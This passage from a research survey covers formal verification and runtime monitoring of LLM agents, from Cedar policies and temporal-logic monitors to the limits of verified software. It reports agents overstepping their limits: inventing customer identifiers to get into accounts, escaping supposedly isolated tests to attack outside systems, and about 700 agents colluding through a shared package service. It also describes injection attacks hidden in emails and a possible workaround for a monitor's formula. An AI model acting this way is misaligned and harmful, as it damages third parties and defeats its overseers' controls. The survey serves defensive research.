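A company might write two policies for an AI agent in Cedar, a language for access rules. One permits the agent to delete approved files, and the other forbids it to delete files that the company must keep for a court case. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", and that Cedar denies any request that no policy permits.

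Another theorem concerns mistakes in the policies. If a policy refers to an attribute that does not exist, evaluating it causes an error, and Cedar ignores the policy. A misspelling of *legalHold* would therefore remove the protection without stopping the agent. Cedar's validator flags such mistakes by comparing policies with a description of the available data. According to the theorem, a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, provided that the requests and data fit the description.

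These proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, but companies run a version written in Rust, a more widely used programming language. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the available tools for verifying Rust could not handle enough of the language, and that programs generated from Lean would be hard to maintain and debug. The Cedar team instead generates millions of random inputs and checks that both versions give the same answer. The team found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through testing.

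PocketFlow, Agenra and Cedar therefore connect their proofs to running software in different ways:

| System | Subject of the proof | Running software | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified PocketFlow | The loop that carries out actions | Python generated from Dafny | A trusted compiler |
| Agenra | The checker, including used-up permissions | Compiled Lean, called from Python | A trusted compiler and trusted Python code |
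| Cedar | Decisions about single requests, the validator and policy analyses | Rust | Random tests against the Lean model |

Cedar's restricted design also allows exact comparisons between policies. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a shop's agent may give a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition narrows the exception, so the agent may now discount an order for 73 limited-edition items, even though the change looks stricter. The comparison shows that the new policy allows more than the old one.

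*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves five analyses of this kind sound and complete. For example, if the analysis that compares two sets of policies finds that they allow the same requests, they do, and if it returns a request on which they differ, the difference is real. The proofs assume that an external solver is correct. Building the framework took 158 hours for the models and 505 for the proofs, after which all five analyses took one working day. As with the rest of Cedar, the production version is written in Rust, and AWS tests it daily against the Lean version.

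In March 2026, AWS made a Cedar-based service for controlling agents generally available (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS recommends treating the language model as untrusted, which is close to Moon and Varshney's assumption. A gateway checks each tool call against the policies and blocks any call they do not permit. An administrator can describe the rules in English for a language model to draft as policies, and the analysis then looks for drafts that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict one another. If only the owner should approve deletions but a draft also lets a deputy approve them, the analysis would not catch the mistake, because the draft contains no logical error.

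The service also depends on a form of effect exclusivity, because it checks only the tool calls that go through the gateway. There is demand for such controls. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from such recommendations.

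Cedar is fast and can be analyzed exactly partly because it leaves out loops and any memory of earlier requests. A policy can check whether a file has the attribute *deletionApproved*, but it can't clear the attribute once the agent has deleted the file. Unless another program clears it, the approval lasts forever, as it did under the first version of the approval rule.

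## Checking norms while the agent runs

A Cedar policy alone cannot stop an agent from using the same approval twice, but a runtime monitor can, because it carries a little information from each step to the next. A monitor placed between the agent and its tools can also block a call before the tool runs.

### How a monitor evaluates a rule

The repaired approval rule requires an earlier approval for each deletion, one that the owner has not withdrawn and the agent has not already used. A monitor does not have to search the whole log at every deletion to check this. It stores one bit per file, b, which is true while there is an unused approval. If bᵢ is the value after step i, then

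bᵢ = approveᵢ ∨ (bᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬withdrawᵢ ∧ ¬deleteᵢ),

starting from b₀ = false. A deletion at step i satisfies the rule if bᵢ₋₁ is true. For a log about one file, the calculation goes like this:

| Step | Event | b before | b after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner approves the deletion | false | true | |
| 2 | The agent reads the file | true | true | |
| 3 | The agent deletes the file | true | false | Satisfies the rule |
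| 4 | A colleague restores the file | false | false | |
| 5 | The agent deletes the file again | false | false | Violates the rule |

The second deletion would pass under the first version of the rule. Each update takes the same time regardless of the log's length, and memory use grows only with the number of files. To prevent violations instead of recording them, the monitor evaluates the rule as if the proposed deletion were already in the log, and blocks the call if the rule fails.

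### Promises about the future

The approval rule is a safety property. Every violation shows at a definite step, and nothing later can undo it. Bollig calls the log up to such a step a bad prefix. A monitor enforces the rule by refusing any step that would complete a bad prefix.

Suppose the office agent must also report every deletion, approved or not: always (delete → eventually report). This duty has no bad prefix, because the report could always come next. A monitor also has no step to block, since the agent violates the duty by never reporting. Logicians call this a liveness property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give a new proof of the well-known theorem that every property of infinite runs combines a safety part with a liveness part. If the office norm is "get approval before each deletion, and report each deletion eventually", a monitor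 can enforce only the approval part.

A deadline turns the duty to report into a safety property, but blocking actions is not enough to enforce it, because an agent can miss a deadline by doing nothing. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) distinguishes events that an enforcer can suppress from events that it can cause. An enforcer with its own email account could cause a report by sending one itself at the last permitted moment. It cannot cause the owner to approve a deletion, but it can suppress a deletion that the owner has not approved.

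Another option is to require the agent to fulfill the duty before the task ends. *MENTOR* (2026), a monitor for tool-using LLM agents, handles obligations that an agent must meet before it declares itself done. When it blocks a call, it also suggests a step that must come first or corrects the call's arguments. Such a monitor could stop the office agent from finishing until it reports its deletions, although an agent that crashes halfway would still never report. *MENTOR* uses a language model to label text such as tool outputs, so its verdicts also depend on those labels.

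### Five rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested how well temporal rules detect attacks. They replayed recorded runs from three public benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic with variables and time limits, and ran no agents themselves. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. STAC consists of chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in harm. R-Judge contains records of agent behaviour labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

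The five rules covered deleting things, switching off protections, paying, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The first was

always, for every action a: destructive(a) → once approved(a),

and the others had the same form. A program sorted tools into these classes by keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer".

| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
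|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across 22 recorded models, the rules flagged between 48.4 and 91.7 per cent of successful attacks. Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. This agreement makes a bug in MonPoly an unlikely explanation for the results, but it is not evidence that the rules are good.

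The rules depend on an agent's history, but the logs contained very little of it. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs includes an approval, because the user sends a single message at the start and the agent then works alone. "Once approved" is therefore always false, so the five rules amount to a ban on risky types of action, and a list of forbidden words would have flagged the same runs.

Many of the alarms on benign runs were technically correct, because the agent acted without a recorded approval. But the formula does not count approval given in the request, such as when a user writes "please pay this bill". In the banking tasks, where the agent is often asked to make a payment, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of benign runs.

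Logged approvals can also mislead. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named *confirm_for_deletion* and then calls *delete*. The monitor counted the agent's own call to *confirm_for_deletion* as an approval and raised no alarm, although the chain is an attack. A rule for the office agent would have to accept approvals only from the owner.

The lack of approvals seems to be specific to attack benchmarks. Kekatos and colleagues also searched τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose policies require the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5 per cent of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the change. The approval rules would therefore have approvals to check in τ-bench, but it contains no attacks to detect.

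Rules that refer to specific data are more precise. Consider two runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the other, it pays an account number that appears only in the text of an attacker's email. The tools and their order are the same, so the generic rule treats the two runs alike. A rule about the payee separates them:

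always, for every payee p: transfer(p) → once known(p),

where *known* means that p appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. For the banking tasks, replacing the generic payment rule with this one cut alarms on benign runs from 44 to 24 per cent, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. That is a drop from 11 alarms to six in only 25 benign runs, but in 700 benign banking runs from many models, the payee rule removed 75 alarms. A first payment to a new supplier still sets it off. And since all these rules take the past from the log, a monitor is only as good as the integrity of its log.

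On R-Judge, the generic rules barely distinguished unsafe records from safe ones. Most of the harm there is in the content, such as leaked private information, misinformation or dangerous advice. The order of the tool calls can look normal in these cases, so detecting the harm requires judging what the text means.

### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, an alarm rate of 29.3 per cent on benign runs makes most alarms false. Suppose one run in 1,000 is a successful attack. In 100,000 runs, the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 29,240 of the 99,900 benign runs, so about one alarm in 420 would be real.

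For half of the alarms to be real, the rules could flag only about 0.07 per cent of benign runs. A test with 123 benign runs is far too small to establish a rate that low. Even if none had set off an alarm, the tester could only say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 2.4 per cent.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the generic rules are suited to selecting runs for human review, not to blocking calls. But a reviewer who reads 419 false alarms for each real one is unlikely to stay attentive. Users might tolerate confirming each flagged payment, but asking them to confirm every action these rules flag would interrupt nearly three in ten benign tasks.

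The alarms often came early enough to be useful. In 52.4 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the harmful call, and in another 17.7 per cent it fired at that call. A monitor able to block calls could have intervened in these cases, but a replay of old logs cannot show what the agent would have done after being blocked.

### What agents do after a block

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested live agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, using two small open models with 9 and 20 billion parameters. In the basic version, the model called tools freely. In the version with the strictest checks, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier, which compared every proposed call with the policy and could reject it with an explanation. The agent had three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected the third, the call went through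 by default so that the task could continue.

A task counted as a safe success if the agent reached the goal without breaking the policy on the way:

| Model and tasks | Success without verifier | Safe success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
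| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

A third version, whose verifier did not have the policy, reached 5.3 per cent safe success at best.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues list this result under the claim that enforcement reduces safe success. The figures do not show a reduction, because safe success was close to zero without the verifier and did not fall in any row with it. The problem was that the verifier failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones.

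Accepting a third rejected attempt by default is odd for a safety mechanism, but it had little effect on the success rates. It happened in only 28 episodes, and when Sah and colleagues counted those as failures instead, no success rate changed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

Made-up identifiers mattered far more. GPT-OSS-20B used them in 93.7 per cent of its retail episodes. In one, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. This agent had no verifier, although Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents invent identifiers when a verifier blocks the legitimate route. The verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of proposals that broke the policy, but one that gets through makes the whole episode unsafe. Sah and colleagues recommend having a program reject any identifier that does not appear in earlier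 tool results.

Agents also rarely completed a task after an intervention. Their completion rate ranged from almost zero to about 21 per cent, depending on the model and domain. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the basic version.

Better recovery is possible, at least in simulation. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tested a formal monitor on missions such as casualty evacuation, with a planner that had no access to the policy. The planner reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. Four in five of the episodes with a refused call still ended in a compliant outcome.

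A monitor can also warn a person instead of blocking the agent. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from past runs and uses it to estimate how likely a violation is from the current state, so its warnings are only as reliable as that chain. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent still completed 80.4 per cent of its tasks.

### Verifying the plan before the run

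*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with planning. Before calling any tool, the language model writes a plan as a small program with states, tool calls and conditions. Dafny then checks that, on every path through the plan, each call meets the tool's requirements, the plan never gets stuck, and the policy's rules hold.

For example, an airline allows a customer to cancel a booking only if none of its flights has taken place. A plan fails verification if it looks up the booking, checks when the customer made it and then cancels it without checking for completed flights. The language model receives the error and can try again, up to eight times. The agent may depart from the finished plan, so a monitor that doesn't use a language model also checks each call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the reason and the remaining steps of the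 plan.

The plan also helps with rules about what the agent must do later. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can check in advance that every complete path through the plan includes this step, while the monitor can only check at the end of the task whether the agent did it.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer, and 43 involving files, documents and command lines. Soteria never violated the formalised rules. On average, it completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, it succeeded on 90.4 per cent of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5 per cent for the best alternative.

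The absence of violations follows largely from the design, because the monitor blocks whatever the formulas forbid and a violation means a breach of those same formulas. The result therefore does not show whether the 98 formulas express the policies. He and his colleagues validated the formulas by hand, and while auditing the results they corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones.

At least one workaround may still be possible. In a run without safeguards, an agent upgraded a booking to business class because business-class bookings qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The policy does not permit this, but Soteria's formula, as printed, accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup shows business class. An agent that upgrades the booking, looks it up again, confirms that no flight has taken place and then cancels would apparently comply with the formula.

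Most of the reduction in violations came from the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, an agent with an unverified plan committed 13 violations. With verified plans built from reusable parts, it still committed 12, because it could depart from them. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero and raised the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

The advantage in task success is less certain. In five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria succeeded on 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor without plans, on 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent on the customer-service tasks. Some models completed fewer of the file and document tasks overall with Soteria. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of them, but only 11.6 per cent without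 a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 per cent.

### Why the two studies disagree

Soteria's results look much better than those in *The Verifier Tax*, partly because the agents were more capable. Capability matters because the agent still has to find a good call after a monitor stops a bad one. Without any safeguards, Opus 4.6 completed 52 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation.

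The type of verifier matters too, and an experiment by He and colleagues isolates its effect better than a comparison between the studies. They compared Soteria with NeMo Guardrails, set up so that a language model judged each call against the written policy. With Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, there were 11 violations both with and without this judge, and none with Soteria. Some of Soteria's rules also require that a value passed to a tool come from an earlier lookup. A program can check this exactly, so such rules can catch made-up identifiers.

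Soteria's agents also had more help after a block, because the plan showed them how to continue. The agents in *The Verifier Tax* had the verifier's criticism and up to three attempts.

Finally, the studies count different things as violations. Sah and colleagues audited every run for missing identity checks, missing customer confirmation and invented data. He and colleagues counted breaches of their own formulas, so a run that passes their check might fail Sah and colleagues' audit. The gap between GPT-OSS-20B's 0 per cent safe success on airline tasks and the 88 per cent for Opus 4.6 with Soteria therefore does not measure the benefit of formal rules.

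### Duties attached to permissions

The office agent's original reporting rule applies only after a deletion without approval. Other duties come with a permission. For example, an agent may install software but must then tell the head of security. Cedar's "permit" and "forbid" rules cannot express such a duty. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a policy engine that can. When the agent asks to install a program, the engine returns both the permission and the duty. It also records a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes.

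The language has two further kinds of rule. A dispensation waives a duty. For example, a payments agent must report certain payments to the US authorities within 15 days unless the other party is legally exempt. A priority determines which of two named rules wins, whereas in Cedar a "forbid" always wins. For example, a priority can let approval from the treasury override the ban on large payments.

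AgenticRei's engine records a duty before the agent gets its result, which guarantees that the duty comes into force but not that the agent fulfils it. Joshi and colleagues leave fulfilment to deadlines and later audits, as organisations do with human staff.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients in a rehabilitation centre, in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their notation allows obligations with a fallback for a missed deadline, in the form "do this within a given time, otherwise do that". An office version might be "report the deletion within an hour, otherwise lose access to the file server". The fallback is a contrary-to-duty norm, and here the enforcer can carry it out without the agent's cooperation.

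A more expressive language also leaves more room for mistakes. The policy for the payments agent forbids everything it does not explicitly permit, and its only permission requires treasury approval, so as printed it would block small everyday payments as well as large ones without that approval. Joshi and colleagues say their language still lacks static analysis to check policies for conflicts. They support their prototype, AgenticRei, with example policies and a preliminary speed measurement of under 10 milliseconds per decision, but they do not report tests of how agents behave under it.

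### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims in the field. They used GRADE, a scheme from medicine with four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Seven of the claims received the lowest grade, which means that larger studies would probably arrive at substantially different figures. Three of these seven concern monitoring:

| Claim | Studies behind it |
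|---|---|
| Runtime enforcement of temporal rules achieves full conformance in closed domains | 2 |
| A probabilistic monitor warns of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | 1 |
| Enforcement reduces safe success (the verifier tax) | 1 |

The two claims with moderate certainty are that no agent scores above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually produce well-formed temporal formulas, though a well-formed formula can still be wrong.

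Each claim started at "high" and lost one level for each type of weakness. The claim about the verifier tax lost three levels, for the study's limitations, its narrow domain and the lack of a second study. Under GRADE's guidelines, observational studies start at "low", so a stricter reader would also lower the two moderate grades. One person selected the studies for the survey, and a later check found 11 relevant records that had been missed and three studies that did not belong.

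Soteria appeared after the survey's search ended, so it has no grade. By the same criteria, its result would lose one level because all the tasks were simulated, and another because no independent group has repeated the experiment.

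## How a proved system can still break its norms

Verified LLM agents are too new to have much of a track record, but verified compilers, operating-system kernels and server programs have one because researchers have spent years trying to break them. A proof about such a program depends on the same four things as a proof about the office agent: a sound check, a model that matches the system, a formula that means what people intended, and a system that doesn't change after it is verified.

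### The record of verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof that clients see the copies as consistent, in a precisely defined sense. The study found 16 bugs:

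| What failed | Location | Bugs | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between model and system | Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk | 11 | Servers crash, hang or return wrong data |
| Meaning of the formula | Specifications | 2 | None yet, but a wrong program could pass |
| Soundness of the check | Tools around the verifier | 3 | Wrong programs appear verified, or the prover does not start |

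None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the complex rules by which the servers coordinate, although Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. In four unverified systems, developers reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year, out of 555 bugs in the sample. The totals aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but all four had protocol bugs.

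Fonseca and colleagues explain the difference by redundancy. Verified code can violate a verified property only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. A single mistake is enough to cause a bug in the surrounding unverified code.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

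One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. It had six wrong-translation bugs in its front end, the unverified part that first processes the source code. A gap in its model of the PowerPC processor caused two more bugs, and it also had a handful of crashes. But CompCert had none of the bugs that all the other compilers had in their middle stage, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could find no wrong translations, despite spending about six years of processor time looking for them.

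### When the model leaves something out

Many of the 11 bugs in connecting code came from ordinary assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data. It also used line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client had put a line break inside a command, so a client could send one command and have the server carry out two.

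An office agent could have the same fault after a verified check. Suppose the verified program approves deleting one file and passes the file's name to the server as text. If the name contains a line break followed by a second delete command, the server deletes two files, but the proof covers only the first deletion.

Code generated from verified code can also fail if the proof leaves out a resource it needs. One such function in Verdi ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory needed to compute it. The more recent *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib. In 105 million test executions, the application code had no memory errors. Both bugs it found were outside the proofs, and one was a buffer overflow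 in the runtime that supports compiled Lean programs. Agenra's permission checker is also compiled Lean, so its trusted base includes that runtime.

Some gaps in a model cause visible failures. CompCert's PowerPC model allowed an instruction to contain the number −44,432, although the real instruction has only 16 bits for the number and can't hold anything below −32,768. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so the user got an error instead of a faulty program, whereas Verdi had no such check to catch its lost snapshots.

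The most careful published list of assumptions is probably the one for seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the system
- hardware that works as modelled, including the caches
- devices that can write directly to memory, which must be absent or well behaved
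- for the proof that secrets do not leak, the absence of channels outside the model, such as the time an operation takes

The seL4 team knows that the last assumption is false. The secrecy proof is still valid, but only for the channels in the model. For virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs' memory, the team asks readers to trust that it listed every necessary condition, because the proof checker can't detect a missing one.

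The list of what users must trust can shrink. On supported processors, for example, it no longer includes the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output. Even a long list helps reviewers, who can concentrate on a few small parts instead of reading the whole kernel.

### When the specification is wrong

A client that gets no reply from a server usually sends its request again, so the server has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's servers did this, but their specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A payment server with this fault could pay the same bill twice. IronFleet's developers already knew of the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they interpreted the formal consistency property differently from Fonseca and colleagues.

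This gap and the other specification bug, a vacuous check in a Chapar example, didn't make any program misbehave, because the programs happened to be correct. Such errors can stay hidden until somebody changes the code and relies on the verifier to catch mistakes.

Wrong specifications have also turned up in cryptographic software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that verification missed in the libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a wrong definition of multiplication.

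Bhargavan (2026), a maintainer of libcrux, wrote in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's revised paper of June contradicts this. Bhargavan also reports on HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the library's 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code.

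### When the checker accepts a false proof

IronFleet's build tool ran Dafny on each file and checked its output to determine whether verification had succeeded. If the underlying prover crashed, Dafny printed a summary with no errors and then a second message about the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. It then treated any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. This happened in practice because the distributed package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start.

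The part of a tool that reasons about proofs can also fail, although none of the tool bugs in the study was in that part. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The developers have since fixed the bug.

An honest user is unlikely to hit such a bug. The risk is greater when language models write the proofs, as they did for PocketFlow, because a model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to use a bug in the checker. A second, independent checker makes this harder. For example, a small separate program can recheck proofs written in Isabelle, which the seL4 team uses for most of its proofs. The team still advises anyone worried about its proof to worry about the assumptions first, and the bug counts support that advice.

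### Drift after verification

Verified code can lose its guarantee as soon as somebody edits it. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts", and his company reruns them on every proposed change before accepting it. Kobeissi compared libcrux with a verified cryptographic library from AWS and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they reran the proofs automatically.

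Rerunning a proof detects only changes in what the verifier reads. For an office agent with a verified approval check, the result would be:

| Change | Does the rerun fail? |
|---|---|
| A programmer breaks the approval check | Yes |
| A programmer removes a safeguard that the specification never required | No |
| An administrator opens a second route to the file server | No |
| The company decides that deputies may no longer approve deletions | No |

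Moon and Varshney trace safety failures in a deployed agent to three sources: a proof that fails, an effect that bypasses the verified interface, and a policy that does not capture what people intended. Dafny reports only the first. Somebody has to look for the other two, and the company may have no reason to do so until something goes wrong.

### Isolation that failed in 2026

A proof about the software around an agent assumes that the agent can affect the world only through that software. In 2026, several companies' models reached real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. No formal proof was involved, but the incidents show how this assumption can fail.

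In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the exercises, which neither side had noticed. If an engineer had built a formal model of the test environment from the prompt, it would have contained no network connection. A proof that Claude could not reach outside systems would then have been correct for that model but would not have applied to the real environment.

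The failure went unnoticed for months. The earliest incident dates from January, but Anthropic began looking for such cases only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs. Because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe.

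OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, through a service from which they all installed software. The service was not designed to keep users' activity separate, and agents could leave messages there using only the permissions they needed to install packages. If a formal model had left out this channel, much as seL4's secrecy proof leaves out timing channels, any proof that one agent could never learn what another knew would have rested on a false assumption.

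Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised this view and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

### What changes in a learned system

A conventional program mostly behaves the same way until someone edits it or its surroundings change, but an agent built on a language model can also start acting differently when the supplier releases a new version of the model, even if nobody touches the company's code. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This change was an improvement, but a bound measured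 on the old version would no longer have applied.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Anthropic replayed parts of Claude Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model continued much less often. A manager might rewrite an agent's instructions in two minutes without anyone thinking of it as a change to a verified system. But if the evidence for a norm comes from tests under the old prompt, those tests need repeating.

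New tools are riskier because even a new proof may miss the problem. Suppose the office agent gets a calendar tool, and the engineer adds "send an invitation" to the list of actions and runs Dafny again. The proof succeeds, but invitations can carry attachments, so the agent can now send company files to outsiders. The policy doesn't forbid this because it was written for emails.

Some inputs fall outside the formal model because its designer assumed the task could be done. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits. Some of its models turned to outside systems after failing to reach the intended target. METR found that the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. A runtime monitor creates a similar situation whenever it blocks the only route an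 agent knows. The agent may then try routes the engineer never modelled, so a test of a monitor should include tasks the agent cannot complete legitimately.

With several agents, a proof about each one separately may not cover what they can do together. In alternating-time temporal logic, agents a and b may each be unable to bring about a leak, so that

¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F leak and ¬⟨⟨b⟩⟩F leak

are both true, while ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F leak is true as well. One might hold half of a password and the other the rest. METR reports that OpenAI's agents achieved milestones together that they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

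Agents may also break norms together. A resilience of two means that a system can tolerate any two violators. That may be enough if violations are rare and independent, but copies of the same learned model are likely to respond in the same way to the same incentive to break a norm. Of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the shared message board, about 700 joined the attack on an outside company.

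### How much confidence a flawless proof supports

Suppose the proof about the office agent contains no mistake. The owner gives a probability of 0.99 that the formula means what she intended, 0.95 that every route to her files goes through the verified program, and 0.90 that nobody has changed the system since. The chance that at least one assumption is false is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

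0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.16.

All three assumptions therefore hold with probability at least 0.84, whether or not they are independent. If they are, the probability is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.846. The agent keeps the norm whenever all three hold, so the owner can be at least 84 per cent confident that it will.

Better proof checking does not raise this figure, because the calculation already treats the proof as perfect. If the checker had one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, the lower limit would be 0.839, so replacing it with a perfect one would add only 0.001. Weekly checks that nobody has changed the system might raise the 0.90 to 0.99, which would bring the lower limit to 0.93.

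The 0.84 is a probability for an office as a whole, not the share of deletions the agent handles correctly. A false assumption can affect every deletion in the same office. Among 1,000 offices with these odds, one would expect up to 160 to have a gap somewhere and the rest to have none.

The norm may still hold in an office with a gap, because the agent may never exploit the gap. If 160 of the 1,000 offices have a gap and a weak agent exploits one gap in ten, the norm holds in 984 offices. If an agent finds and exploits every gap, the norm holds in only 840. A more capable agent can therefore lower confidence to the limit of 0.84, but not below it.

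The probabilities in this example are guesses, and an owner would rarely have data for better ones, so testing the assumptions directly is often more useful than refining the numbers. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the parts around a proof, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. The tests duplicate network messages, make disk operations fail, and give the verifier false programs to see whether it rejects them. For the office agent, an engineer could try to open an outside website from inside the sandbox before every deployment. This would reveal an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests, but not an indirect route like the one OpenAI's agents found.

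## What no general verifier can do

An owner can raise her confidence in a proof by testing its assumptions. Several papers argue that a deeper obstacle would remain, because no program can decide in general whether an AI system keeps a norm. Most of their arguments derive from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### From halting to breaking a norm

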